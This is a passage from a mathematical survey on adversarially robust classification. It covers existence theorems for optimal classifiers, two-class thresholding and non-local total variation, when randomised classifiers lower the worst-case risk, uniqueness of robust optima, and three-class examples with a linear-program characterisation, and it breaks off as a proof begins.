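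If every class has a density in Euclidean space, the two models agree at every budget. Pydi and Jog show that the points at distance exactly ε from a set have zero volume, so including the edge of the ball adds only a set of mass zero to the vulnerable set. Finite data sets have no density, and a standard budget can be an exceptional value. The distance between two 8-bit images in the max norm is a multiple of 1/255, so the usual budget of 8/255 is exactly half of a possible distance, 16/255.

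### Why an optimum might not exist

The adversarial risk might have an infimum that no classifier attains, just as 1/x², an example that Awasthi and colleagues use, gets arbitrarily close to 0 as x grows but never reaches it. Without an attacker, the Bayes classifier exists because we can build it one input at a time, but this construction fails once there is an attacker.

The standard alternative, called the direct method, starts with a sequence of classifiers whose risks approach the infimum. The next step is to find a subsequence that converges in some sense. If the limit is an allowed classifier whose risk is no higher than the limit of the risks, that classifier is optimal.

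Hard classifiers can fail at the second step. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed on [0, 1], and the n-th classifier divides the interval into 2^n equal stripes, labeled 1 and 2 alternately. Any two of these classifiers disagree on exactly half of the interval, so no subsequence converges in the ordinary sense.

The stripes do converge if we compare only averages. A sequence f^n converges weak* to f if, for every class i and every integrable function q, the integral of f_i^n q tends to the integral of f_i q. For example, let q equal one on [0, 0.3] and zero elsewhere. The integral of f_1^n q is then the total length within [0, 0.3] that has label 1, which tends to 0.15. Label 1 likewise tends to fill half of every other subinterval, so the weak* limit is the constant classifier (1/2, 1/2), which is not a hard classifier.

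The weak* limit of a sequence in F is also in F, because weak* limits keep the entries non-negative and summing to one. Every sequence in F has a weak* convergent subsequence by the Banach–Alaoglu theorem. Without an attacker, this is enough to prove that F contains an optimum, because the risk is 1 − Σ_i ∫ f_i dμ_i and weak* convergence preserves integrals of this kind.

### Why compactness alone does not settle the adversarial case

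Oscillation between labels is not itself the obstacle. Once the stripes are narrower than ε, the attacker can always reach a wrong label, so each striped rule has an adversarial risk of 1. The limit (1/2, 1/2) has a risk of only 1/2, so taking the limit lowers the risk, as the direct method requires. García Trillos and colleagues express the attacker's effect on such rules as a penalty on variation:

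R_open(f) = R(f) + Σ_i ∫ sup_{x′ : d(x, x′) < ε} (f_i(x) − f_i(x′)) dμ_i(x).

The added term measures how much an allowed attack can lower the probability of the correct class. For a smooth classifier on Euclidean space and class densities ρ_i, it is approximately ε Σ_i ∫ |∇f_i(x)| ρ_i(x) dx when ε is small.

The difficulty comes from sets of measure zero, which don't affect weak* convergence but which the attacker can use. Suppose all the data belongs to class 1 and fills [0, 1] uniformly. One classifier gives label 1 everywhere, and another gives label 2 at the rational numbers and label 1 elsewhere. The two have the same integral against any integrable function, because the rational numbers have total length zero. But every ball contains a rational number, so the adversarial risk is 0 for the constant classifier and 1 for the other. A weak* limit determines a classifier only up to changes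 on sets of measure zero, and some versions of it may be far from optimal.

A proof therefore has to choose a good version of the limit. With two classes, f_2 = 1 − f_1, so only one function needs adjusting. García Trillos and colleagues explain that an earlier two-class proof, by Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, relies on this. With three or more classes, adjusting each coordinate separately can make the probabilities sum to more than one. For example, at a point where regions with labels 1, 2 and 3 meet, raising each coordinate to its largest nearby value gives (1, 1, 1).

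### The multiclass theorem and its proof

García Trillos and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes, the distributional problem has an optimal classifier in F and an optimal attack that together form a saddle point. The cost c must be symmetric, zero when the input does not move, and lower semicontinuous. For a cost that takes only the values 0 and ∞, lower semicontinuity means that a limit of moves with cost 0 also has cost 0. This holds for c_ε but not for the open-ball version, where moves of length 0.9ε, 0.99ε and so on have cost 0 but a move of length ε has cost ∞. The theorem also requires a compactness condition, which for c_ε means that every bounded sequence of inputs has a convergent subsequence. This is true in Euclidean space but not in infinite-dimensional spaces of functions.

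They then show that, with cost c_ε, some Borel classifier is optimal in both the distributional and the closed-ball models. It is also optimal in the open-ball model for all but countably many budgets, by the comparison of balls.

Their proof first looks for guarantees instead of classifiers. Let g_i(x) be a probability of a correct answer that the classifier secures for an input x of class i, wherever the attacker moves it. (With a general cost, the attacker's payment counts towards the guarantee.) The variables s_i(x) in the linear program of the last section played this role. The aim is to maximise Σ_i ∫ g_i dμ_i, subject to a constraint for every set A of classes and every choice of one point x_i from each of them:

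Σ_{i in A} g_i(x_i) ≤ 1 + c_A,

where c_A is the lowest total cost of bringing the chosen points to a common location. With cost c_ε, the guarantees of points in conflict can sum to at most one, and points that cannot meet do not constrain each other.

Optimal guarantees yield a classifier through the formula

f_i(x′) = max{ 0, sup_x (g_i(x) − c(x, x′)) }.

With cost c_ε, f_i(x′) is the supremum of the class-i guarantees within ε of x′. This is again a supremum over a closed ball, so f_i may not be Borel measurable.

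García Trillos and colleagues avoid this by approximating c_ε from below with continuous costs c_n. In Euclidean space, their construction gives

c_n(x, x′) = min{ n, n · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε) }.

The function c_n is still 0 for moves of up to ε, and beyond that it rises steeply until it reaches n. Since no move can gain the attacker more than 1, there is no net gain from moving farther than ε + 1/n. For each c_n there are continuous optimal guarantees g^n, and the formula turns them into a classifier f^n. Each f_i^n is Borel because it is a supremum of continuous functions.

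As n grows, a subsequence of the g^n converges weakly* to some g*. The limit satisfies the constraints for c_ε, because c_n never exceeds c_ε. The optimal values for c_n also converge to the optimal value for c_ε. García Trillos and colleagues prove this by using compactness to show that a subsequence of the optimal attacks for c_n converges to an attack that c_ε allows. So g* is optimal, and it remains to find a classifier with these guarantees.

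For this last step, the published proof defines f_i*(x′) as the upper limit of f_i^n(x′), separately for each class. These functions are Borel and lie between 0 and 1, but the proof does not check that they sum to at most 1, and for a general sequence in F they may not. In the stripes example, almost every point gets each label infinitely often, so both upper limits are 1 and they sum to 2.

We can close this gap by averaging the guarantees before taking the limit. By Mazur's lemma, suitable averages of the g^n converge to g* at almost every point, not just weakly*. So there are sets X_i, each containing all the mass of μ_i, such that g* satisfies the constraints for every choice of points from them. Let f_i*(x′) be the supremum of g_i* over the points of X_i within ε of x′, or zero if there are none. Points of different classes within ε of the same x′ are in conflict, so the values f_i*(x′)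 sum to at most one, and we can assign any leftover probability to class 1. By Lusin's theorem, we can choose each X_i to be a countable union of compact sets on which g_i* is continuous, which makes f_i* Borel. Wherever the attacker moves an input x in X_i, f* gives class i probability at least g_i*(x), so f* is optimal.

### What was known for two classes

With two classes, a hard classifier amounts to a set A of inputs that get one label, while all others get the other. Awasthi and colleagues prove that some universally measurable A in Euclidean space minimises the closed-ball risk if at least one of the two class measures has a density. The example of the stripes does not prevent their proof from finding an optimum among hard classifiers, because only the vulnerable sets need to converge. These are unions of balls of radius ε, so they cannot form ever-thinner stripes. Any sequence of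 sets A_n has a subsequence whose vulnerable sets converge everywhere except on a set of zero volume. Awasthi and colleagues also show that some optimal A is a union of closed balls of radius ε.

This paper extends a conference version, also from 2021, by adding the density assumption and allowing any norm rather than only some. It also corrects two errors, one in the definition behind the result about balls and one in a claim about measurability in general metric spaces. That claim covered every universally measurable A, but the corrected theorem requires A to be Borel.

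Pydi and Jog use a different method in Euclidean space. They show that the mass of the vulnerable set, as a function v of A, satisfies

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B),

which lets them apply a classical theory of robust statistical tests. They obtain an optimal A among the Lebesgue measurable sets, a larger collection than the Borel sets. For more general metric spaces that contain midpoints, they prove that the order of play does not affect the optimal value, but not that an optimal classifier exists.

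García Trillos and colleagues credit *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* and a companion paper with the first proof that a Borel optimum exists for two classes in Euclidean space. They describe their own two-class result, obtained by thresholding an optimal soft classifier, as an alternative proof. Their main advance is to allow any number of classes, along with more general spaces and costs. With three or more classes, their existence theorem guarantees an optimum only in F, and every optimal classifier may have to be soft. Kim and Kwon rely on this theorem to study how optimal classifiers computed from samples converge as the sample grows.

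## Two classes: the relaxation is exact

The existence theorem of the last section guarantees an optimal classifier in F, but that classifier may be soft. With two classes, we can always turn a soft classifier into a hard one whose adversarial risk is no higher. To do this, we choose a cut-off t and give label 1 wherever f_1(x) is at least t. García Trillos and colleagues state the result for optimal classifiers, but their argument works for every f in F.

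### The thresholding proof

Since f_2 = 1 − f_1, the function f_1 describes the whole classifier. For t in (0, 1], let A_t be the set where f_1(x) ≥ t, and let h_t be the hard classifier that gives label 1 on A_t and label 2 elsewhere. Any number v between 0 and 1 is the length of the set of cut-offs t with t ≤ v, so

f_1(x) = ∫_0^1 1{f_1(x) ≥ t} dt,

where 1{...} is one if the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. A soft classifier is therefore an average of its thresholded versions. The same holds for the loss under attack, which we can check separately for each class:

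- Let x be an input of class 1, and let m be the infimum of f_1 over the ball around x. The loss of f is 1 − m. The rule h_t survives every attack exactly when f_1 is at least t throughout the ball, which means t ≤ m. It fails for t between m and 1, a set of length 1 − m.
- Let x be an input of class 2, and let M be the supremum of f_1 over the ball. The loss of f is M. The rule h_t fails when f_1(x′) ≥ t for some x′ in the ball. This is true for every t below M and false for every t above M, so h_t fails on a set of length M.

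Integrating over the data and exchanging the order of integration gives

R_ε(f) = ∫_0^1 R_ε(h_t) dt.

An average cannot be lower than every value in it, so some h_t has an adversarial risk no higher than that of f.

If f is optimal, no h_t can do better than f, so almost every h_t is optimal too. In fact, h_t is optimal for every t in (0, 1]. Since almost every cut-off gives an optimal rule, there are cut-offs t_n that increase to t for which every h_{t_n} is optimal. If h_t fails on an input of class 2, so does every h_{t_n}, because A_t lies inside A_{t_n}. If h_t fails on an input of class 1, then m < t, so m < t_n once n is large, and h_{t_n} fails there too. The risk of h_t is therefore at most the limit of the risks of the h_{t_n}, which is the optimal risk. Setting t = 1/2 shows that, with two classes, choosing the more probable label turns an optimal soft classifier into an optimal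 hard one.

These thresholded rules are the rules h_U from the section on probabilistic classifiers, because with two classes h_U gives label 1 when U is at most f_1(x). The identity above therefore means that the matching penny gap is zero when the label is drawn this way. This happens because the sets A_t are nested. If some point of the ball minimises f_1, moving a class-1 input there defeats every h_t that any allowed move could defeat, so seeing the draw doesn't help the attacker.

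Thresholding each class separately does not work with three classes. If f(x) = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), a cut-off of 0.3 selects two labels and a cut-off of 0.5 selects none.

### Two conflicting points

Suppose there are three possible inputs, x_1, z and x_2. Class 1 has mass 0.6 at x_1, and class 2 has mass 0.4 at x_2. The attacker can move either data point to z, but can't move x_1 to x_2 or the reverse. For any f, sending both points to z produces a loss of

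0.6 (1 − f_1(z)) + 0.4 f_1(z) = 0.6 − 0.2 f_1(z),

which is at least 0.4. Always answering 1 has a risk of exactly 0.4, so this is the optimal risk.

Suppose a soft classifier has f_1 equal to 0.9 at x_1, 0.5 at z and 0.2 at x_2. The attacker does best by moving both points to z, so the classifier's adversarial risk is 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.5. Thresholding f_1 gives four hard rules.

| Cut-off t | Label at x_1 | Label at z | Label at x_2 | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk |
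|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| above 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Half of the cut-offs give a risk of 0.4 and half give 0.6, and the average is 0.5, as the identity requires.

When f is not optimal, a cut-off of 1/2 can raise the adversarial risk even though other cut-offs lower it. If f_1 is 0.45 everywhere, the soft classifier has an adversarial risk of 0.6 · 0.55 + 0.4 · 0.45 = 0.51. Choosing the more probable label gives 2 everywhere and raises the risk to 0.6, while any cut-off up to 0.45 gives 1 everywhere and lowers it to 0.4.

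### Robustness as a penalty on the boundary

The last section split the open-ball risk into the ordinary risk and a term for the damage that moving the inputs can add. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, write the second term as ε times a non-local total variation:

R_open(f) = R(f) + ε TV_ε(f).

The total variation of a function measures how much the function goes up and down, usually by integrating the size of its gradient. This version is non-local because it compares values at points up to ε apart instead of using the gradient.

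For a hard classifier that gives label 1 on a set A, the penalty ε TV_ε is the sum of two masses:

- the class-1 mass inside A that lies within ε of the outside;
- the class-2 mass outside A that lies within ε of A.

These are the data points that the classifier gets right until the attacker moves them. They lie in two strips of width ε, one on each side of the decision boundary, so a longer boundary through populated regions exposes more data. According to *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026), if the class measures have continuous densities ρ_1 and ρ_2, TV_ε approaches the ordinary total variation with weight ρ_1 + ρ_2 as ε goes to 0. For a hard classifier, this is the length of the boundary (or its area, in three dimensions), with each part weighted by the density of data there.

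For example, let the inputs be uniform on a unit square. Inside a disc of radius 0.1 at the centre, class 2 has probability 0.6, and elsewhere class 1 has probability 0.9. The Bayes classifier gives label 2 inside the disc and label 1 elsewhere. Its ordinary risk is lower than that of the constant rule, which gives label 1 everywhere, by 0.2 times the area of the disc, or 0.0063. With a Euclidean budget of 0.02, however, an adversary can also move correctly classified points across the disc's boundary. These points have a class-2 mass of 0.0068 just inside the boundary and a class-1 mass of 0.0124 just outside. Together they add 0.0192 to the risk, about three times the reduction, so the constant rule has the lower adversarial risk. Giving the whole disc label 2 leads to a lower adversarial risk than the constant rule only if the disc's radius is more than about 15 times the budget.

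Image-processing researchers use similar objectives to remove noise from pictures. Suppose a region Ω contains all of class 1 and none of class 2. The ordinary risk of A is then the mass of data on which A and Ω disagree, and the best robust classifier is a set that stays close to Ω but has a short boundary. Bungert and colleagues also prove that, for every positive budget in Euclidean space, some optimal A has a smooth boundary, meaning one that is locally the graph of a continuously differentiable function. This holds even if every Bayes classifier has an irregular boundary.

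Subtracting the ordinary risks from the thresholding identity leaves

TV_ε(f) = ∫_0^1 TV_ε(h_t) dt,

which is known as a coarea formula. Bungert and colleagues use it to prove that an optimal hard classifier exists in the open-ball model. They take a sequence of hard classifiers whose risks approach the infimum, pass to a weak* limit, which may be soft, and threshold the limit. For the ever-thinner stripes of the last section, every cut-off turns the soft limit into a constant classifier. Under mild conditions on the space, the proof works for every budget, whereas the multiclass theorem covers the open-ball model only outside a countable set of budgets.

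Bungert and Schmitt express the two-class total variation as a maximum of linear functions. When f_1 is continuous and vanishes at infinity, the total variation is a maximum over pairs of random walks, one for each class, with steps no longer than ε. Each walk amounts to a randomised attack because it assigns every x a probability distribution over destinations. Minimising the risk then becomes a saddle-point problem, for which algorithms already exist in image processing. The optimal classifiers lie in the larger space of bounded functions, where the supremum is usually not attained.

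As García Trillos and colleagues point out, the split into ordinary risk and total variation holds for any number of classes, and only the coarea formula requires exactly two.

### Pairing points of opposite classes

The two-class problem also has a formula for the optimal risk that mentions no classifier. In Euclidean space, two closed balls of radius ε share a point exactly when their centres are at most 2ε apart. The attacker can therefore pair mass of class 1 with mass of class 2 at most 2ε away, and send both halves of each pair to their midpoint. The optimal adversarial risk in the closed-ball model is the largest mass that can be paired in this way:

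min_f R_ε(f) = max_π π(X × X).

Here π ranges over measures on pairs (x_1, x_2) with d(x_1, x_2) ≤ 2ε whose first marginal is at most the class-1 measure μ_1 and whose second marginal is at most the class-2 measure μ_2.

One direction is short. Suppose the attacker pairs an amount δ at x_1 with an equal amount at x_2 and sends both to z. Whatever f does at z, its loss on the pair is

δ (1 − f_1(z)) + δ f_1(z) = δ.

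Adding up the pairs shows that no classifier has a risk below the paired mass.

The other direction follows from the duality theorem behind the multiclass existence proof. In that theorem, the attacker sorts the data into groups of points that can meet, with at most one point from each class. A group that takes mass δ from each of its classes has weight δ, and the optimal robust accuracy is the smallest possible total weight. With two classes, a group is either a single point or a pair. If every point stays single, the total weight is 1, and each pair of weight δ lowers it by δ. The smallest total is therefore 1 minus the largest paired mass.

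When both classes have frequency 1/2, we can write this as an optimal transport problem between the two class distributions:

min_f R_ε(f) = 1/2 · (1 − D), where D = min P(d(X_1, X_2) > 2ε).

The minimum is over all ways of drawing X_1 from class 1 and X_2 from class 2 jointly. D is the least mass that must move more than 2ε to turn one distribution into the other. Bhagoji et al. and Pydi and Jog developed this form of the result. At ε = 0, D is all the mass that must move, and the formula gives the risk of the Bayes classifier.

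In the example with weights 0.6 and 0.4, the attacker can pair a mass of 0.4, which equals the optimal risk. In a longer chain, the attacker has to choose the pairs together. On the real line, let class 1 have mass 0.30 at 0 and 0.20 at 4, let class 2 have mass 0.25 at 2 and 0.25 at 6, and let the budget be 1. Each point can pair only with its immediate neighbours. An attacker who starts by pairing 0.20 between 2 and 4 can add only 0.05 between 0 and 2, for a total of 0.25. Pairing 0.25 between 0 and 2 and 0.20 between 4 and 6 gives 0.45. The hard rule that assigns class 1 up to 3 and class 2 beyond it is correct under every allowed attack on the points at 0 and 6 and wrong on the other two, so its risk is also 0.45. Both the pairing and the rule are optimal, because the pairing shows that no rule can have a risk below 0.45 and this rule attains it.

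### Why other papers found that randomisation helps

Several papers on two-class problems have results that seem to contradict thresholding but are compatible with it, because they change the problem in different ways. Pinot and colleagues prove that for every deterministic classifier in their setting, there is a mixture of classifiers with a better worst case. Meunier and colleagues argue that both players need to randomise.

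Pinot and colleagues change the attacker by penalising it for moving inputs. Their classifiers are signs of continuous functions, and their attacker can move each input by at most a fixed distance. It maximises the error rate minus λ times the penalty, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty is either the fraction of the data moved or the average distance moved. They add the penalty because an attacker without one has no reason to avoid pointless moves. With two Gaussian classes, for example, such an attacker can push every point towards the midpoint. The Bayes boundary stays where it was, so neither the attacker nor the classifier can improve. Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium trivial.

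A penalised attacker moves only the points that can cross the boundary. If the penalty depends on the fraction of data moved, the attack empties the strip just inside the class-1 region of class-1 data. The classifier's best reply is to assign the strip to class 2, which changes the attacker's best reply. Pinot and colleagues prove that under either penalty no deterministic classifier and deterministic attack are best replies to each other.

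The thresholding identity also fails when the attacker is penalized for moving mass. Let x_1 and x_2 be the only inputs, each with mass 1/2 and one from each class, and suppose the attacker can move either point to the other with a penalty of 1/2 per unit of mass. A constant classifier is wrong half the time without any attack, so the attacker scores 1/2. If a classifier labels both points correctly, the attacker can swap them to make it always wrong, and subtracting the penalty of 1/2 again leaves a score of 1/2. No hard classifier does better. But if f_1 is 3/4 at x_1 and 1/4 at x_2, moving a point raises the chance of an error from 1/4 to 3/4, and the penalty cancels this gain, so the attacker scores only 1/4.

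Randomising helps here because the attacker incurs the full penalty for a move that changes the answer only half the time. If moves within the budget carry no penalty, the optimal risk in this example is 1/2 for both hard and soft classifiers.

Meunier and colleagues keep the free attacker but restrict the classifiers. They fix a family with parameters θ, such as the weights of one network architecture, and let the defender choose a probability distribution over θ. They prove that the order of play does not affect the optimal value, assuming that the loss is bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. The 0-1 loss for two classes meets this condition if the network's score is continuous and a score of exactly zero counts as an error. An optimal attack always exists under their assumptions, but an optimal mixture may not, so they obtain approximate equilibria. The theorem does not imply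 that a mixture beats the best hard rule outside the family.

In their example on the real line, the family has only two members, f and g, and mixing them evenly lowers the risk from 1 to 3/4. The mixture gives class A probability 1 in the middle and 1/2 on either side. A cut-off up to 1/2 yields the rule that always answers A, with risk 1/2, and a higher cut-off yields a rule that answers A only in the middle, with risk 1. These two risks average to 3/4, which matches the mixture's risk. The better rule, which always answers A, is not in the family.

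Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) turned this into a general account of when randomising helps. Their starting point is a base set of hard classifiers. As an earlier section explained, the risk of a mixture is the average risk of its members minus the expected matching penny gap. A mixture therefore beats the best member of the base set exactly when

expected matching penny gap > average risk of the members − lowest risk in the base set.

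If the base set contains only f and g, the gap is 1/4 and the right-hand side is zero, so the mixture gains 1/4. If the base set also contains the rule that always answers A, the right-hand side becomes 1/2 and the same mixture no longer helps.

For two classes, they also show that at least one thresholded version of a given mixture is a deterministic rule that does at least as well as the mixture. If a randomised ensemble picks one of M hard classifiers with equal probability, the thresholded versions are voting rules that answer 1 if at least k members answer 1, for k from 1 to M. The ensemble's adversarial risk is the average of these M rules' adversarial risks, so at least one rule does no worse than the ensemble. With three members, the rules require at least one vote, a majority or unanimity, and the majority rule may be worse than the ensemble. With unequal probabilities, each rule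 compares a weighted vote with a cut-off.

A classifier that adds random noise to its input has the same kind of deterministic counterpart, which outputs 1 if the probability that a noisy copy of the input gets label 1 is at least t. Randomised smoothing is the special case t = 1/2.

The region where at least k classifiers in an ensemble predict 1 is a union of intersections of the regions where the individual classifiers predict 1. A base set that is closed under unions and intersections therefore already contains all these threshold rules. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that randomised ensembles offer no advantage over single classifiers from such a set. The set of all measurable rules is closed in this sense, but the set of linear classifiers is not, because two half-planes can intersect in a wedge.

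A fixed network architecture is also a restricted family, so a mixture of trained networks can outperform each of its members. A voting rule that matches the mixture has to run every network on each input, while the mixture runs only one, drawn at random. Randomising may therefore save computation even where it cannot lower the optimal risk.

### Is the optimal rule unique?

The thresholding identity implies that a soft classifier is optimal exactly when the hard classifier h_t is optimal for every t in (0, 1]. If two hard optima are nested, any average of them is a soft optimum.

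Optimal hard classifiers are often not unique. In the chain of four points, the rule that switches from class 1 to class 2 at position 3 has an adversarial risk of 0.45 and an ordinary risk of 0.45. Another rule assigns class 1 up to and including position 1, class 2 between 1 and 3, class 1 from 3 until just before 5, and class 2 from 5 onwards. Its adversarial risk is also 0.45, but its ordinary risk is 0, so the first rule loses accuracy on unperturbed data without being any more robust.

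Bungert and colleagues show that if A and B are optimal sets, so are their union and intersection. They use this to construct a smallest and a largest optimal set, up to sets of measure zero. In their example, four data points lie at the corners of a square with side 2ε, and opposite corners share a class. Any set that contains the open balls around the class-1 corners and avoids the balls around the class-2 corners has zero risk, so points outside the four balls can go to either class.

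Differences of this kind seem harmless, and *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proposes a definition that ignores many of them. Two optimal sets A and B are equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel set that contains A ∩ B and lies inside A ∪ B is also optimal. The optimum is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal sets are equivalent in this sense. The definition does not simply ignore sets of mass zero, because the attacker can exploit them.

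If the data has a density and ε is positive, the optimum is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack leaves almost no moved data at points where the two classes are equally likely.

On the real line, Frank can find all the optima for many distributions. Every optimum is equivalent to a union of intervals that are longer than 2ε and have gaps longer than 2ε between them. If the densities are continuous, a boundary point a with label 1 on its right must satisfy

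ρ_1(a + ε) = ρ_2(a − ε),

and the mirror image of this condition holds where label 1 is on the left. Comparing the risks of the few sets that meet these conditions gives the optima.

The results vary a good deal between distributions:

- **Two equally frequent Gaussian classes with the same variance.** The optimum is unique as long as ε is less than half the distance between the means, and it is the Bayes rule, which switches label at the midpoint. For larger ε, both constant rules are optimal.
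- **Two Gaussian classes with the same mean, where class 1 is narrower and has the higher peak.** The optimum is unique for every ε. It gives label 1 to an interval around the mean, which widens as ε grows. With equal frequencies and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the interval ends at ±1.36 when there is no attacker and at ±2.35 for ε = 0.5.
- **Inputs uniform on [−1, 1], where class 1 has probability 1/4 up to 0 and 3/4 above it.** The Bayes rule is unique and switches at 0, but the robust optimum is not unique for any positive ε.

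In the last case, suppose ε is less than 1/3 and the rule switches from 2 to 1 at a point y between −ε and ε. The attacker defeats it on class-1 inputs up to y + ε and on class-2 inputs from y − ε, with total mass

1/8 + 3/8 (y + ε) + 1/8 + 3/8 (ε − y) = 1/4 + 3/4 ε.

Since y cancels, all these rules are equally robust. But their ordinary risk is 1/4 + |y|/4, so the rule that switches at 0 is best. Frank concludes more generally that choosing carefully among robust optima can reduce the loss of accuracy on unperturbed data.

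This choice remains even when the optimum is unique up to degeneracy. Let class 2 have density 1/5 between −1/4 and 1/4, and let class 1 have density 3/5 on the rest of [−1, 1]. For ε = 0.15, predicting class 1 everywhere is optimal, with an adversarial risk of 0.10, and this optimum is unique up to degeneracy. Predicting class 2 between −0.1 and 0.1 instead leaves the adversarial risk unchanged, because the attacker can still push almost all the class-2 points in that interval out of it and cannot push any class-1 point in. But it lowers the ordinary risk from 0.10 to 0.06, which makes the second rule clearly preferable, although the definition treats the two as equivalent.

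Uniqueness in Frank's sense also matters for training, because *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) links it to whether minimising a convex loss also minimises the adversarial 0-1 risk. Frank's procedure for finding all the optima works only on the real line. In higher dimensions, every optimum is equivalent to a union of balls of radius ε, but which distributions have a unique optimum is still an open problem.

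## Three or more classes: when probabilities lower the risk

The two-class proof used a single random cut-off to turn a soft classifier into a family of hard ones. This doesn't work with three classes because thresholding each f_i separately can give an input two labels or none.

A cleverer way of drawing hard rules might still work. It would need a random hard classifier h that labels the whole of a ball i with probability equal to the infimum of f_i over that ball, for every class i and every ball around a data point of that class. The average adversarial risk of the hard rules would then equal that of f. But sometimes no such h exists. Suppose the attacker can send class 1 to the inputs p12 and p13, class 2 to p12 and p23, and class 3 to p13 and p23, and let

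f(p12) = (1/2, 1/2, 0), f(p13) = (1/2, 0, 1/2), f(p23) = (0, 1/2, 1/2).

Since f_1 is 1/2 at both p12 and p13, h would have to give label 1 to both of them half the time and to neither of them the other half. When neither gets label 1, p12 gets label 2 and p13 gets label 3. The same requirement for class 2 then means that p23 must have label 2, and for class 3 that it must have label 3, but a hard rule can give p23 only one label.

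### Three points that conflict in pairs

García Trillos and colleagues (in their paper on multimarginal optimal transport) and Dai and colleagues independently found data for which this obstruction matters. Three data points, one from each class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1. Each has weight 1/3, and distance is Euclidean. Each pair of ε-balls meets once ε reaches 0.5, but all three share a point only once ε reaches 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, the distance from a corner to the centre. At ε = 0.55, the balls therefore overlap in pairs but have no common point.

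Where two balls overlap, let f give each of their classes probability 1/2, and on the rest of ball i, let it give class i probability 1. Wherever the attacker moves a data point, its true class has probability at least 1/2, so the adversarial risk is 1/2.

A hard classifier cannot classify any two of the data points correctly under attack, because it would have to give two labels to the overlap of their balls. It is therefore correct under attack on at most one of the three, so its adversarial risk is at least 2/3, which a constant classifier achieves. The randomisation gap, the difference between the lowest adversarial risks of hard and soft classifiers, is at least 1/6.

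It is exactly 1/6, because no soft classifier has a risk below 1/2. Let g_i be the lowest probability that f gives to class i anywhere in ball i. At a point in the overlap of balls 1 and 2, the probabilities of classes 1 and 2 sum to at most one, so g_1 + g_2 ≤ 1. The same holds for the other two pairs. Adding the three inequalities gives g_1 + g_2 + g_3 ≤ 3/2, so the robust accuracy, which is a third of this sum, is at most 1/2. (An attacker who splits each data point evenly between its two overlaps holds every classifier to this value.)

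We can see where the gain comes from by drawing labels from f with one random number U, as in the section on probabilistic classifiers. The draw then selects one of two hard rules:

| Random number | Overlap of 1 and 2 | Overlap of 1 and 3 | Overlap of 2 and 3 | Class that withstands attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U below 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| U above 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each rule has a risk of 2/3. The class-2 point is vulnerable under both, but in different places. An attacker who does not know U has to choose one of the two overlaps and succeeds only half the time. The class-2 point carries a third of the data, so this lowers the risk by half of 1/3, which is the 1/6.

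Choosing the most probable label can give twice the risk of f in this example, which is the most that the general bound for this method allows. Both labels are equally probable in each overlap, so we have to break ties. If we choose 1 in the overlap of 1 and 2, 2 in the overlap of 2 and 3, and 3 in the overlap of 1 and 3, then every data point has a wrong label somewhere in its ball, and the risk is 1.

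### Unequal weights and a shared point

Now let the weights be w_1 ≥ w_2 ≥ w_3, with a sum of one. If w_1 is at most 1/2, we can write the robust accuracy as

w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + w_3 g_3 = (w_1 + w_2 − 1/2)(g_1 + g_2) + (w_1 + w_3 − 1/2)(g_1 + g_3) + (w_2 + w_3 − 1/2)(g_2 + g_3).

The three coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1/2, and each sum of two g's is at most one, so the accuracy is at most 1/2. If w_1 is more than 1/2, the accuracy equals

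w_2 (g_1 + g_2) + w_3 (g_1 + g_3) + (w_1 − w_2 − w_3) g_1,

which is at most w_1. The best soft robust accuracy is therefore the larger of w_1 and 1/2. (Dai and colleagues print this value as the optimal loss, but it is the accuracy.) The best hard rule always answers 1 and has accuracy w_1.

So there is a gap exactly when w_1 < w_2 + w_3, and its size is 1/2 − w_1. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, randomising raises the robust accuracy from 0.40 to 0.50. With weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, randomising doesn't help. When there is a gap, all three coefficients in the first formula are positive, so an optimal classifier must make every pair of g's sum to one, which guarantees exactly 1/2 to each class, including the rarest.

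When there is a gap, no hard classifier can belong to a saddle point, because the classifier in a saddle point must attain the lowest risk over F, and here no hard classifier does. García Trillos and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a flawed argument. They argue that the classifier could always become perfect by relabelling the places where the attacker has sent the misclassified points, but they overlook attacks that send points from a second class to the same places.

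If the three balls share a point z, the attacker can send everything there. Whatever f does at z, its accuracy is then at most w_1 f_1(z) + w_2 f_2(z) + w_3 f_3(z), which cannot exceed w_1. Always answering 1 is optimal, and the gap is zero. These are the possibilities for three data points of different classes:

| Which balls meet | Best soft robust accuracy | Best hard robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
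| None | 1 | 1 |
| Only those of classes i and j | 1 − min(w_i, w_j) | 1 − min(w_i, w_j) |
| Class j's ball meets both others, which do not meet | max(w_j, 1 − w_j) | max(w_j, 1 − w_j) |
| All pairs, with no common point | max(w_1, 1/2) | w_1 |
| All three at a common point | w_1 | w_1 |

In the equilateral triangle with equal weights, both optimal risks are 0 for budgets below 0.5. At 0.5, the hard risk jumps to 2/3 and the soft risk to 1/2. At 0.577, the soft risk also reaches 2/3. Randomising helps only between these two budgets, when the attacker can confuse any two of the classes but not all three at once.

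### A linear program for finite data

The same reasoning works for any finite data set. Let data point v have input x_v, class y_v and weight w_v, and let g_v be the probability of a correct answer that the classifier guarantees for v under every allowed attack. A conflict is a set of data points of different classes whose balls share a point, and here a single data point also counts as one. Dai and colleagues prove that the best robust accuracy over F is the value of the following linear program:

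maximise Σ_v w_v g_v, subject to g_v ≥ 0 and Σ_{v in e} g_v ≤ 1 for every conflict e.

The proof has two parts:

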